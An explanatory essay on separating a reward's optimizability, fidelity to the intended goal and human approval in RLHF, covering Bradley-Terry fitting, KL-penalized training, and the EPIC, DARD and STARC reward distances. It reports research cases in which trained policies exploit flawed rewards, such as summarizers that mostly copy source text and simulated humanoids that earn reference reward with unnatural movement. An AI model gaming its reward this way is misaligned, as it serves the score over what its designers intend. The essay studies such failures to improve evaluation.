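# Whether an objective can be learned and whether it is the right one: how to measure the two apart

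## What a reward is and three things one can ask of it

In machine learning, a reward is a number assigned to something a system has done. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the system over repeated trials so that it receives higher rewards. The system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action it might take next in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a piece of text. The model is itself the policy, because it already assigns a probability to every possible text.

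Suppose a website hosts long personal posts and uses a summarizer, the policy, to put a two-sentence summary at the top of each. In one post, a tenant says their landlord will not return a deposit, and admits in the fifth paragraph to having broken a window. Summary A mentions the window, while Summary B leaves it out but reads more smoothly. Something has to decide which summary gets the higher number, for this post and for millions of others.

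A programmer could write a *reward function*, a fixed rule for computing the number. Summarization researchers have long used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is easy to compute, but counting shared words cannot determine whether the window matters. The alternative is a *reward model*, a second model that engineers fit to human judgements. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses how much this changes. Classical reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment. Here the designers build the reward, so it can be wrong in a way that a game's score cannot.

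### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that has already learned the basic task by imitating human examples, and then proceeds in three steps.

People first compare outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built almost exactly the summarizer imagined above, for Reddit posts. They showed hired labelers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and eventually released 64,832 comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had tried a similar task a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

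Next, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives summary A the score $r_A$ and summary B the score $r_B$, then the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73 comparisons in 100. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The error on a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example, the error is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B.

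The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its predictions, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that each summary has one underlying strength that people's choices reflect with some noise. A 73 per cent preference for A could come from labelers who are all unsure, or from two groups with firm preferences, one that cares about facts and one that cares about style, and the fitted scores would be the same. Lambert describes the result as, at best, many-sided preferences compressed into one number.

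In the last step an algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs score higher, while charging it for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a post drawn from the training set $S$, and $y$ is a summary drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over summaries drawn from $\pi_\theta$,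 and it is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

If training has made summary A twenty times as likely as it was at the start, its log ratio is about 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty lowers A's score from 1.5 to 1.2. At $\beta = 0.03$, which they used for Reddit posts, it lowers the score only to about 1.41. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

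The objective has a known best answer, which shows how hard it pushes:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Whatever odds the starting policy gave A against B, the ideal end point multiplies them by $e^{(1.5-0.5)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that factor is 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and B all but disappears. Real training stops short of this. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their policy was still well below it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

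*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the same recipe, with the same stages and the same two formulas, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the drift penalty. But developers of leading models now run many rounds of training and supplement RLHF with rewards that a program can check, such as a reward for a correct mathematical answer.

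A reward model can also improve outputs without further training of the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the summarizer writes N candidates for one post, the reward model scores each, and the site publishes the top one. Only the ranking of the candidates counts, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. Best-of-N is also a convenient way to compare two rewards under the same optimization pressure. When Stiennon and colleagues did this, summary quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with a learned reward model.

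### Three questions about one objective

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the intended reward, people's judgements and the training reward. The *intended reward* is the score that would express what the designers want. In the paper's experiments, it is the correctness of an answer or a program. People's judgements substitute for the intended reward, and the *training reward*, the score the policy is trained to raise, substitutes for those judgements.

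Either substitution can lose something, and Stiennon and colleagues measured both losses. Their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a set of comparisons, slightly more than the 73 per cent on which the researchers agreed with each other. The reward model added an error of its own, a bias toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

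So a single question, "is this a good reward?", hides at least three.

*Optimizability* is how readily a given policy raises a given training reward under a given training method, so it can be assessed only when all three are specified. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that works well for one language model can give another almost no signal to learn from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a related problem in practice. The model that scores highest on the benchmark can be a poor choice for RLHF if it was trained from a different base model than the policy.

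*Semantic fidelity* is how well the training reward ranks outcomes as the intended reward would, including outcomes that appear only after training. Those later outcomes account for much of the difficulty. On pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, ROUGE agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labelers about 57 per cent of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, the same ROUGE formula agreed with them about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

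*Human approval* is how favourably people judge the outputs under the conditions in which they are asked. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program, while the reference answers for the passages came from people with no time limit. The same output can pass under one set of conditions and fail under the other. In RLHF, approval is used to build the training reward and, very often, to test the finished policy.

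The three can come apart one at a time.

A reward can train a policy well and please people without being the right one. Ziegler and colleagues produced such a reward unintentionally when they trained summarizers on 60,000 human labels. A majority of labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the policies had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news, and labelers liked a simple rule that copies the first three sentences even better. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn, perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. The failure was partial, since the researchers' own reading found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and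 29 of 30 news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. However, labelers from the same company both supplied the training data and evaluated the results, a method the researchers called "perilous", since it shows only that the policy fits its raters' judgments.

**A reward that is right and picks out summaries people like, but barely trains the policy.** Suppose a reward model gives scrambled text a score of −1 and every readable summary a score between 0.90 and 0.91, in exactly the order that the intended reward would give. Best-of-N works perfectly with it, and readers like the summaries it selects. But the starting policy writes only readable summaries, so they all earn nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training can then be arbitrarily slow, even when the ranking contains no mistakes. The policy would change little even if training reached its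 ideal end point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.01 shifts the odds between the best and the worst readable summary by a factor of only 1.11. Stretching the scores would help, and engineers routinely normalize them, but a scale set on a wide mix of text that includes scrambled text leaves the gap about as small as before.

**A reward that trains well and is right, but whose results people dislike.** Say the website buys its comparisons from careful readers who have the full post and as much time as they want. They choose A over B because the broken window bears on who is in the right. The reward model learns this preference, training goes smoothly, and the summarizer now mentions the window. Then the site adds a thumbs-up button. Visitors who glance at a summary for five seconds find it blunt, tenants resent seeing their admissions at the top of the page, and ratings drop. If the site treats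 the ratings as decisive, it will retrain the summarizer towards B and make it worse by the site's original standard. Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to produce this case, because the people who might dislike the result are usually the kind of people whose comparisons built the reward, so it usually errs towards pleasing them.

### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

A summary's faithfulness is harder to measure than its word count. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which they call *constructs*, meaning properties that one cannot observe directly and has to infer from measurements. *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs are distinguishable.

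The website might measure faithfulness in two ways, by expert grades and by counting how many of the post's key facts appear in the summary. If the two measures agree across many summaries, that is convergent evidence. But if both also closely track the thumbs-up rate, all three may be measuring popularity, and more agreement among them would not rule that out. A fuller check measures several constructs, each by several methods, and compares the results in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

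There are several views on how to judge an objective. One is to train a policy on the reward and measure how much of the intended reward it achieves. Another is to compute a mathematical distance between the training reward and the intended reward, so that the verdict does not depend on how one particular training run went. Others doubt that any intended reward exists apart from what people would endorse, so they use human judgement as the standard. In the psychometric view, none of these measures is enough alone, and several should be used together to check that they agree when they measure the same property and not when they measure different ones.

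## Judging a reward by the policy it trains or by comparing it with the intended reward

The website publishes summaries, and the policy writes them, so the most direct way to test a reward is to train a policy on it and grade the results. Researchers in robot control have turned this into a definition of a good reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots, traces the definition to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. They separated the reward that an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges the agent. The best reward is the one whose trained agent has the highest expected fitness:

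$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning method $\mathcal{A}$ produces from it in environment $M$, and $F$ is the designer's grade. The definition doesn't require $R$ to resemble $F$, and a reward that differs from the designer's goal can serve that goal better. If a robot hand has to pick up a cube, the designer cares how often it succeeds, but the reward may also include credit for moving the gripper closer and touching the cube. An untrained hand almost never completes a grasp, so it would have almost nothing to learn from if only completed grasps were rewarded.

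The grade also reflects things a designer might never think to check, such as how the size of the scores interacts with the learning method. In one run from the same study, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm's button-pressing task. All eight passed the checks on their code, but the arm succeeded 89 per cent of the time when trained on the best one and never when trained on the worst.

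### One grade with two possible causes

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this test the rollout method (a rollout is one recorded run of a policy). They object that a bad grade may mean either that the reward is wrong or that the training method failed to optimize a correct reward. The second case is a false negative. The reward in the previous section that ranked every summary correctly but barely trained the policy would produce one.

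A false positive is a wrong reward whose policy happens to behave well where the designer tests it. In Gleave and colleagues' example, an agent can reach one of three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the test gives the learned reward's policy a perfect score. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

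A direct comparison of the scores exposes the error while A is still available. Measured from their averages, the intended scores are 1, 0 and −1 and the learned scores are 1, −1 and 0. The products of the paired numbers sum to 1, and the squares in each set sum to 2, so the correlation $\rho$ is 1/2. Gleave and colleagues convert a correlation into a *Pearson distance*:

$$D_\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

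The distance is 0 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. In this example it is 0.5.

That distance depends on which states are counted. It is 0.5 if all three count equally. If only A and C count, it is 0, because both rewards rank A first. If only B and C count, it is 1. The mistake also can't be identified from the distance alone. Learned scores of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C are also at a distance of 0.5 from the intended ones, but they rank B first, so an agent trained on them goes wrong from the start.

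### When two rewards amount to the same thing

Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing rewards in tasks with several steps, because rewards with very different values can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of three cells called start, middle and goal. The intended reward is 1 for any step that ends in the goal and 0 for any other step. To speed up learning, an engineer gives the cells *potentials* of 0, 5 and 10, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. The robot now earns 5 for moving from start to middle and 6 for moving from middle to goal, and loses 5 for each step back. Every route from start to goal earns the same extra 10, so the robot gains nothing by wandering. If the engineer had instead added 5 for reaching the middle and subtracted nothing for leaving it, the robot could have earned more by pacing back and forth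 than by finishing.

This technique is *potential shaping*. In general it changes a reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. (The corridor ignores discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ there.) Over a whole run the additions cancel, apart from the potential of the first state, which the policy does not control, and that of the last, which discounting shrinks towards zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment. They also proved that any other added term changes them for some reward in some environment. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is harmless too.

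A useful distance should therefore be zero between rewards that differ only in these ways. Gleave and colleagues designed one with this property, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step puts each reward into a canonical form from which the shaping has disappeared:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula takes the reward for a step, adds the average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where it begins and the average reward over all steps. Shaping changes the reward for the step and these averages by amounts that cancel.

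In the corridor, the cancellation leaves the step from start to middle with a canonical value of −1/3 under both rewards, if every cell is an equally likely destination. Under the intended reward, the step earns 0 and all three averages are 1/3, so the canonical value is 0 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3. Under the shaped reward, the step earns 5 and the averages are 1/3 for leaving the middle, 16/3 for leaving the start, and 1/3 overall, so the canonical value is 5 + 1/3 − 16/3 − 1/3 = −1/3.

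The second step is to choose a *coverage distribution*, a collection of transitions on which to compare the two rewards, and to compute the Pearson distance between their canonical values over that collection. For the corridor's two rewards, this distance is 0. Gleave and colleagues also built two rewards for a small grid with the same best route as long as every move works as intended. The EPIC distance between these two rewards is 0.27. On a slippery floor their best routes differ, because one reward heavily penalizes going over a cliff beside the path, and a robot that might slip does better to walk further from the edge.

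A small distance comes with a guarantee. Let $R_A$ be the intended reward and $R_B$ the learned one, with best policies $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$, and let $G$ be the total discounted reward that a policy can expect. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The left side is the *regret*, the intended reward lost by optimizing the wrong objective perfectly. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the intended reward, and $K$ accounts for imperfect coverage. If one of the two policies makes some transition twenty times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 20.

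The regret bound is loose. If the intended reward is always 1 or −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, every policy's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so regret can never exceed 200. Even with perfect coverage, the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance, so once the distance exceeds 0.125, the bound is above 200 and rules out no possible regret.

In practice, the distance can be more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, measured how far each was from the intended reward, and trained new policies on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below are totals of the intended reward, and values closer to zero are better.

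| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, random and expert movement | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
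| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The adversarial rewards come from a method that trains a reward and a policy together. The policies trained alongside these two rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. But the rewards turned out to be nearly useless when the researchers used them to train new policies from scratch. A designer who had judged the rewards by the original policies would have accepted both, so false positives can occur in practice.

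Mirage is a reward that the researchers built to defeat their own method. It matches the intended reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the true one. A point moving at random rarely gets near the false goal, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards when the comparison uses random movement. It looks bad only when the coverage includes runs that steer around the wall and then stray. Gleave and colleagues note that the rollout method has the same weakness, since it gives no information about places that the tested policy never visits.

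### Impossible transitions and the size of a loss

The corridor calculation averaged over jumps that the robot cannot make, such as one straight from the start to the goal. This is harmless when a programmer wrote the reward, because the formula gives a sensible value for any transition. But a learned reward has been trained only on real transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, to which a learned reward will assign a more or less arbitrary score. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to sample next states that could follow from the current one.

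In the DARD paper's test with a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from labels trained a policy that scored 82.3, while a reward learned from comparisons trained one that scored 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the intended one, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better. DARD is less reliable when neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned scores then outweighs the real differences.

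Wulfe and colleagues also trained two policies in a task where an agent has to dodge bouncing balls, one on the intended reward and the other on a shaped version of it. Graded by the intended reward, the first scored 9.6 and the second 12.0. Both EPIC and DARD give a distance of zero between the two rewards, so the scores differ because the shaped reward was easier to learn from, not because the two reward different behavior. The shaped reward would have seemed the more faithful one from the returns alone.

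*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote, objects to how EPIC's guarantee measures loss. The guarantee's bound scales with the overall size of the intended reward, which can be very large even when policies have little to gain or lose. Suppose the earlier example has a fourth state, D, which the agent can never reach and which both rewards score at 100. Suppose also that the learned reward reverses the user's order of the other three states, so that the intended scores are 2, 1, 0 and 100 and the learned scores are 0, 1, 2 and 100. With all four states counted equally, the correlation is 0.9995 and the EPIC distance is about 0.016. Yet the agent goes to C, where the intended reward is 0 instead of the 2 it could have had. That loss is negligible relative to 100, but it is the largest possible loss because the agent can never reach D.

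Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, that measure loss against the range of returns policies can actually achieve. These distances also disregard a further harmless difference between rewards. If an action leads to one of two states on the toss of a coin, paying 10 for the first and nothing for the second has the same average as paying 5 for either. No policy gains or loses by the switch, but EPIC can count the two rewards as different. One STARC canonical form removes this difference along with any shaping:

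$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

The function $\tau$ gives the probability of each next state, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from following a fixed policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. One then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

Every STARC distance $d$ has an upper bound on regret. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the intended return of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its return under the training reward, and suppose that training moves the policy from $\pi_1$ to some $\pi_2$ that scores at least as well on the training reward. Then

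$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi) - \min_{\pi} J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. Gleave and colleagues' theorem covers only perfectly optimized policies, whereas this one covers training that stops anywhere along the way, which is where real training stops. There is also a lower bound. For any two rewards, some change of policy exists that the training reward does not penalize and that loses at least a constant $L$ times the same quantity. The upper bound means that a small distance is enough to keep the worst-case loss small. The lower bound means that a large distance always reflects a possible loss of comparable size, so the measure never raises an alarm over differences that cannot matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property, and that any distance with both must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

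They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built in the same way. In a larger environment, a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the intended one, 1.26 for a merely similar reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. These estimates are in the right order, but the true distance for the equivalent reward is 0, and a guarantee about small distances is of little use if even an equivalent reward gets a large estimate.

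STARC's improvement also has a drawback, because it ties the distance to one environment. Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the environment out of EPIC because a transition that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment. If state D might later become reachable, it is useful to know whether the rewards match there.

### What the distances require

All three distances compare two rewards, so they measure fidelity only when one of the two is the intended reward or a trusted stand-in. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them where a dataset already contains ground-truth rewards. They also need adequate coverage of transitions, which is harder to get in larger environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only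 in small environments. Elsewhere, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and a reward can score well on a sample and still permit high regret, as theorems in a later section make precise.

A reward's closeness to a reference reward may not predict how well the policy it trains will perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, computed the EPIC distance between rewards written by a language model and the benchmarks' reference rewards. On ten robot-arm tasks, the written rewards averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But when the results were pooled across tasks, distance had almost no relation to how well the trained robots did. The rank correlations were −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of locomotion tasks, although on individual tasks they reached 0.4 in either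 direction. Five rounds of revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference.

This is good evidence for Singh's point that the best reward to learn from need not look like the goal, but weaker evidence against EPIC. Gleave and colleagues' clearest successes separated rewards at distances below 0.1 from rewards above 0.4, and most of the written rewards fall within a narrower band. Their own maze results also become unreliable when distances are similar. The reward learned from comparisons was further from the intended one than the reward learned from labels, yet it gave the better return in the altered maze. The researchers also took their transitions from competent policies, which reveal little about the states a policy visits early in training. Distance probably works best for detecting badly wrong rewards, with the details of training deciding the outcome among roughly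 right ones.

The reference rewards also had faults. Two members of the research team watched recordings of 67 policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine had earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. The team then wrote simple scripts that earned comparable rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Measuring a reward's distance from such a reference, or basing a grade on the reference, counts its faults as part of the goal.

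### Language models and the missing target

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply EPIC, DARD or STARC to the rewards that train language models. The closest use of EPIC is in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies reward models built on systems that process both images and text. The test environments had a ground-truth reward to compare with, and fine-tuning brought the reward models closer to it in every environment.

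Two studies of language models come near the idea with simpler measures. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rewards of five existing reward models, each from the outputs of a language model before and after training on it, without looking at the reward model itself. The reconstructions had rank correlations with the originals of 0.81 to 0.89. Because two rewards can agree on average and still differ where it matters for training, the researchers also trained a new policy on each reconstruction. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new policy's outputs to those of the original policy 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to an even split. In all five cases, the higher the correlation, the less of the original reward the new policy lost. This is only a hint that comparing scores could predict training outcomes for language models too, since there were just five cases,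 all of them fairly close.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did something similar with small models trained to avoid toxic text. They recovered several rewards that separated toxic from harmless sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mostly gave low scores to toxic sentences, while others mostly gave high scores to harmless ones. Good behaviour is compatible with many rewards, which is also why the A-B-C agent can pass its test. In both studies, though, the target was another reward model or classifier. A perfect match would show that the researchers had recovered the training reward, but not that this reward was the intended one.

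Applying EPIC to a summarizer would require adapting it. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same post, so two equally good reward models can differ by an arbitrary constant on each post. Subtracting each post's average score would remove that difference, much as EPIC's canonical form removes shaping.

Scale is a harder problem because EPIC and STARC treat a reward and ten times that reward as identical. This is correct if training simply maximizes the score, but under RLHF's drift penalty, the size of the scores matters. In the earlier example, a one-point lead for summary A at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplied its odds against B by about 22,000. Dividing every score by ten reduces that factor to 2.7. The two rewards therefore train very different summarizers, even though the EPIC or STARC distance between them is zero.

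Coverage is even harder. The starting policy is easy to sample from, but its samples are most likely to miss the texts that matter most after training, because training makes some texts much more likely than they were. If a summary becomes twenty times as likely, $K$ rises to at least 20 and EPIC's guarantee loosens by the same factor.

Those who judge a reward by the policy it trains can reply more simply that nobody can compute the distance to an unknown target. If the website had a formula for a good summary, it could train on that formula without comparing anything. Gleave and colleagues concede that comparison with a true reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks", and they suggest two workarounds. One is to query the true reward a limited number of times, perhaps at great expense, and build a stand-in from the answers. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then a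 reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. This would suit a benchmark, where many users could share one expensive reference, but somebody still has to establish $\epsilon$.

The other suggestion is to learn rewards by different methods and see which of the learned rewards cluster, on the theory that independent methods are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. This requires the methods to be independent. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favoured long summaries, and if several reward models pick up the same bias from similar comparisons, they will cluster even though they are all wrong.

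The reply also applies partly to the rollout method. The fitness $F$ in Singh's definition also expresses what the designer wants, and a designer who cannot write down the intended reward cannot use it to grade a policy. But a rollout requires judging only the texts that the trained policy produces, whereas a distance requires intended scores for a wide range of possible texts, including bad ones that no sensible policy would write. A robot's designer can count successful grasps, but somebody has to read summaries, so a test of them can be no better than the reader's judgement.

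## The case for human judgement as the standard

If a test of summaries can be no better than the reader's judgement, one response is to make that judgement the standard. Nobody has written down the intended reward for a two-sentence summary. If someone proposed a formula and it kept preferring summaries that careful readers of the full post rejected, the website would discard the formula and continue to rely on the readers' judgement. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likewise blamed the reference reward, not their own idea of walking, when simulated humanoids earned high reference rewards with unnatural movements.

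Even when a program can check the answers, somebody has to decide that passing those checks is what matters. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) score reward models against checked answers and state the assumption behind this, that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. For those who take human judgement as the standard, a criterion that nobody would endorse even after thinking it through has no authority over what a system should do.

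People make mistakes, but those who treat human judgement as the standard can reply that people would change their minds if someone showed them the mistake. This is a good reply, though it makes corrected judgement the standard, and developers rarely collect corrected judgements.

### Three judgements that share a name

A *quick rating* is one given at a glance, like a click on the website's thumbs-up button. An *informed judgement* comes from someone with the relevant material and skill and no time limit. *Reflective endorsement* is what a person would still stand by after learning every relevant fact and hearing the best objections. Nobody can collect it, and two people might still disagree after reflecting fully.

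The argument from authority supports reflective endorsement, but much of the data used in RLHF is closer to quick ratings. Informed judgement is the practical compromise between the two. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to it for graphic design in *TASTE*. They paid ten professional designers about $90 an hour to compare AI-generated images with the design brief on screen. The designers had no time limit, though the researchers suggested about two minutes per evaluation.

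A quick rating isn't always a worse version of an informed one. Suppose a visitor to the website prefers summary B, which leaves out the broken window. If reading the fifth paragraph would change the visitor's mind, the click was poor evidence of what they endorse. But the visitor might read it and still prefer B because they think a public page shouldn't advertise a tenant's admission. In that case the site's operators have learned of a consideration that its careful readers missed.

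Quick ratings can also be unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with ten participants after three days, and they preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was 74 per cent where they had first called a response much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but a preference that reverses within three days can't have been a settled view both times.

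### Agreement with labels, and its ceiling

Developers apply the human standard by collecting preference labels and reporting a reward model's *accuracy*, the share of reply pairs it ranks the same way as the labels. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. The best dedicated reward model they tested matched 66.6 per cent of the votes. How good that is depends on how often people agree with each other.

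Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. On one pair the labelers split 11 to 11, and on the other all 22 chose the same summary. No reward model can match more than half of the votes on the first pair, so its best possible accuracy over both is 75 per cent. In general, if a share $p_i$ of people prefers one output in pair $i$, the highest possible agreement with individual votes over $n$ pairs is

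$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

Five designers judged each pair in TASTE. They were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1 per cent and split 3–2 on 46.6 per cent. The average share of designers who sided with the majority was therefore 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6, or 0.741. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, and treat it as the level a model should aim for.

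That figure looks too high, because the formula counts each designer's own vote in the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69. Leaving out the designer's own vote, and counting a tie as half, lowers the value of a 3–2 split from 0.6 to 0.3 and the average to about 0.60. The small model the researchers trained on their data reached 0.611, so it may already do about as well as a designer, although the published ceiling suggests a wide gap. The nine existing systems they tested scored between 0.499 and 0.543, which is poor by either measure.

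The ceiling also depends on how annotators are asked to judge. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of preference labels at 60 to 75 per cent. In its own small test, annotators agreed more often on which of two texts was better when they first scored qualities such as logic and readability.

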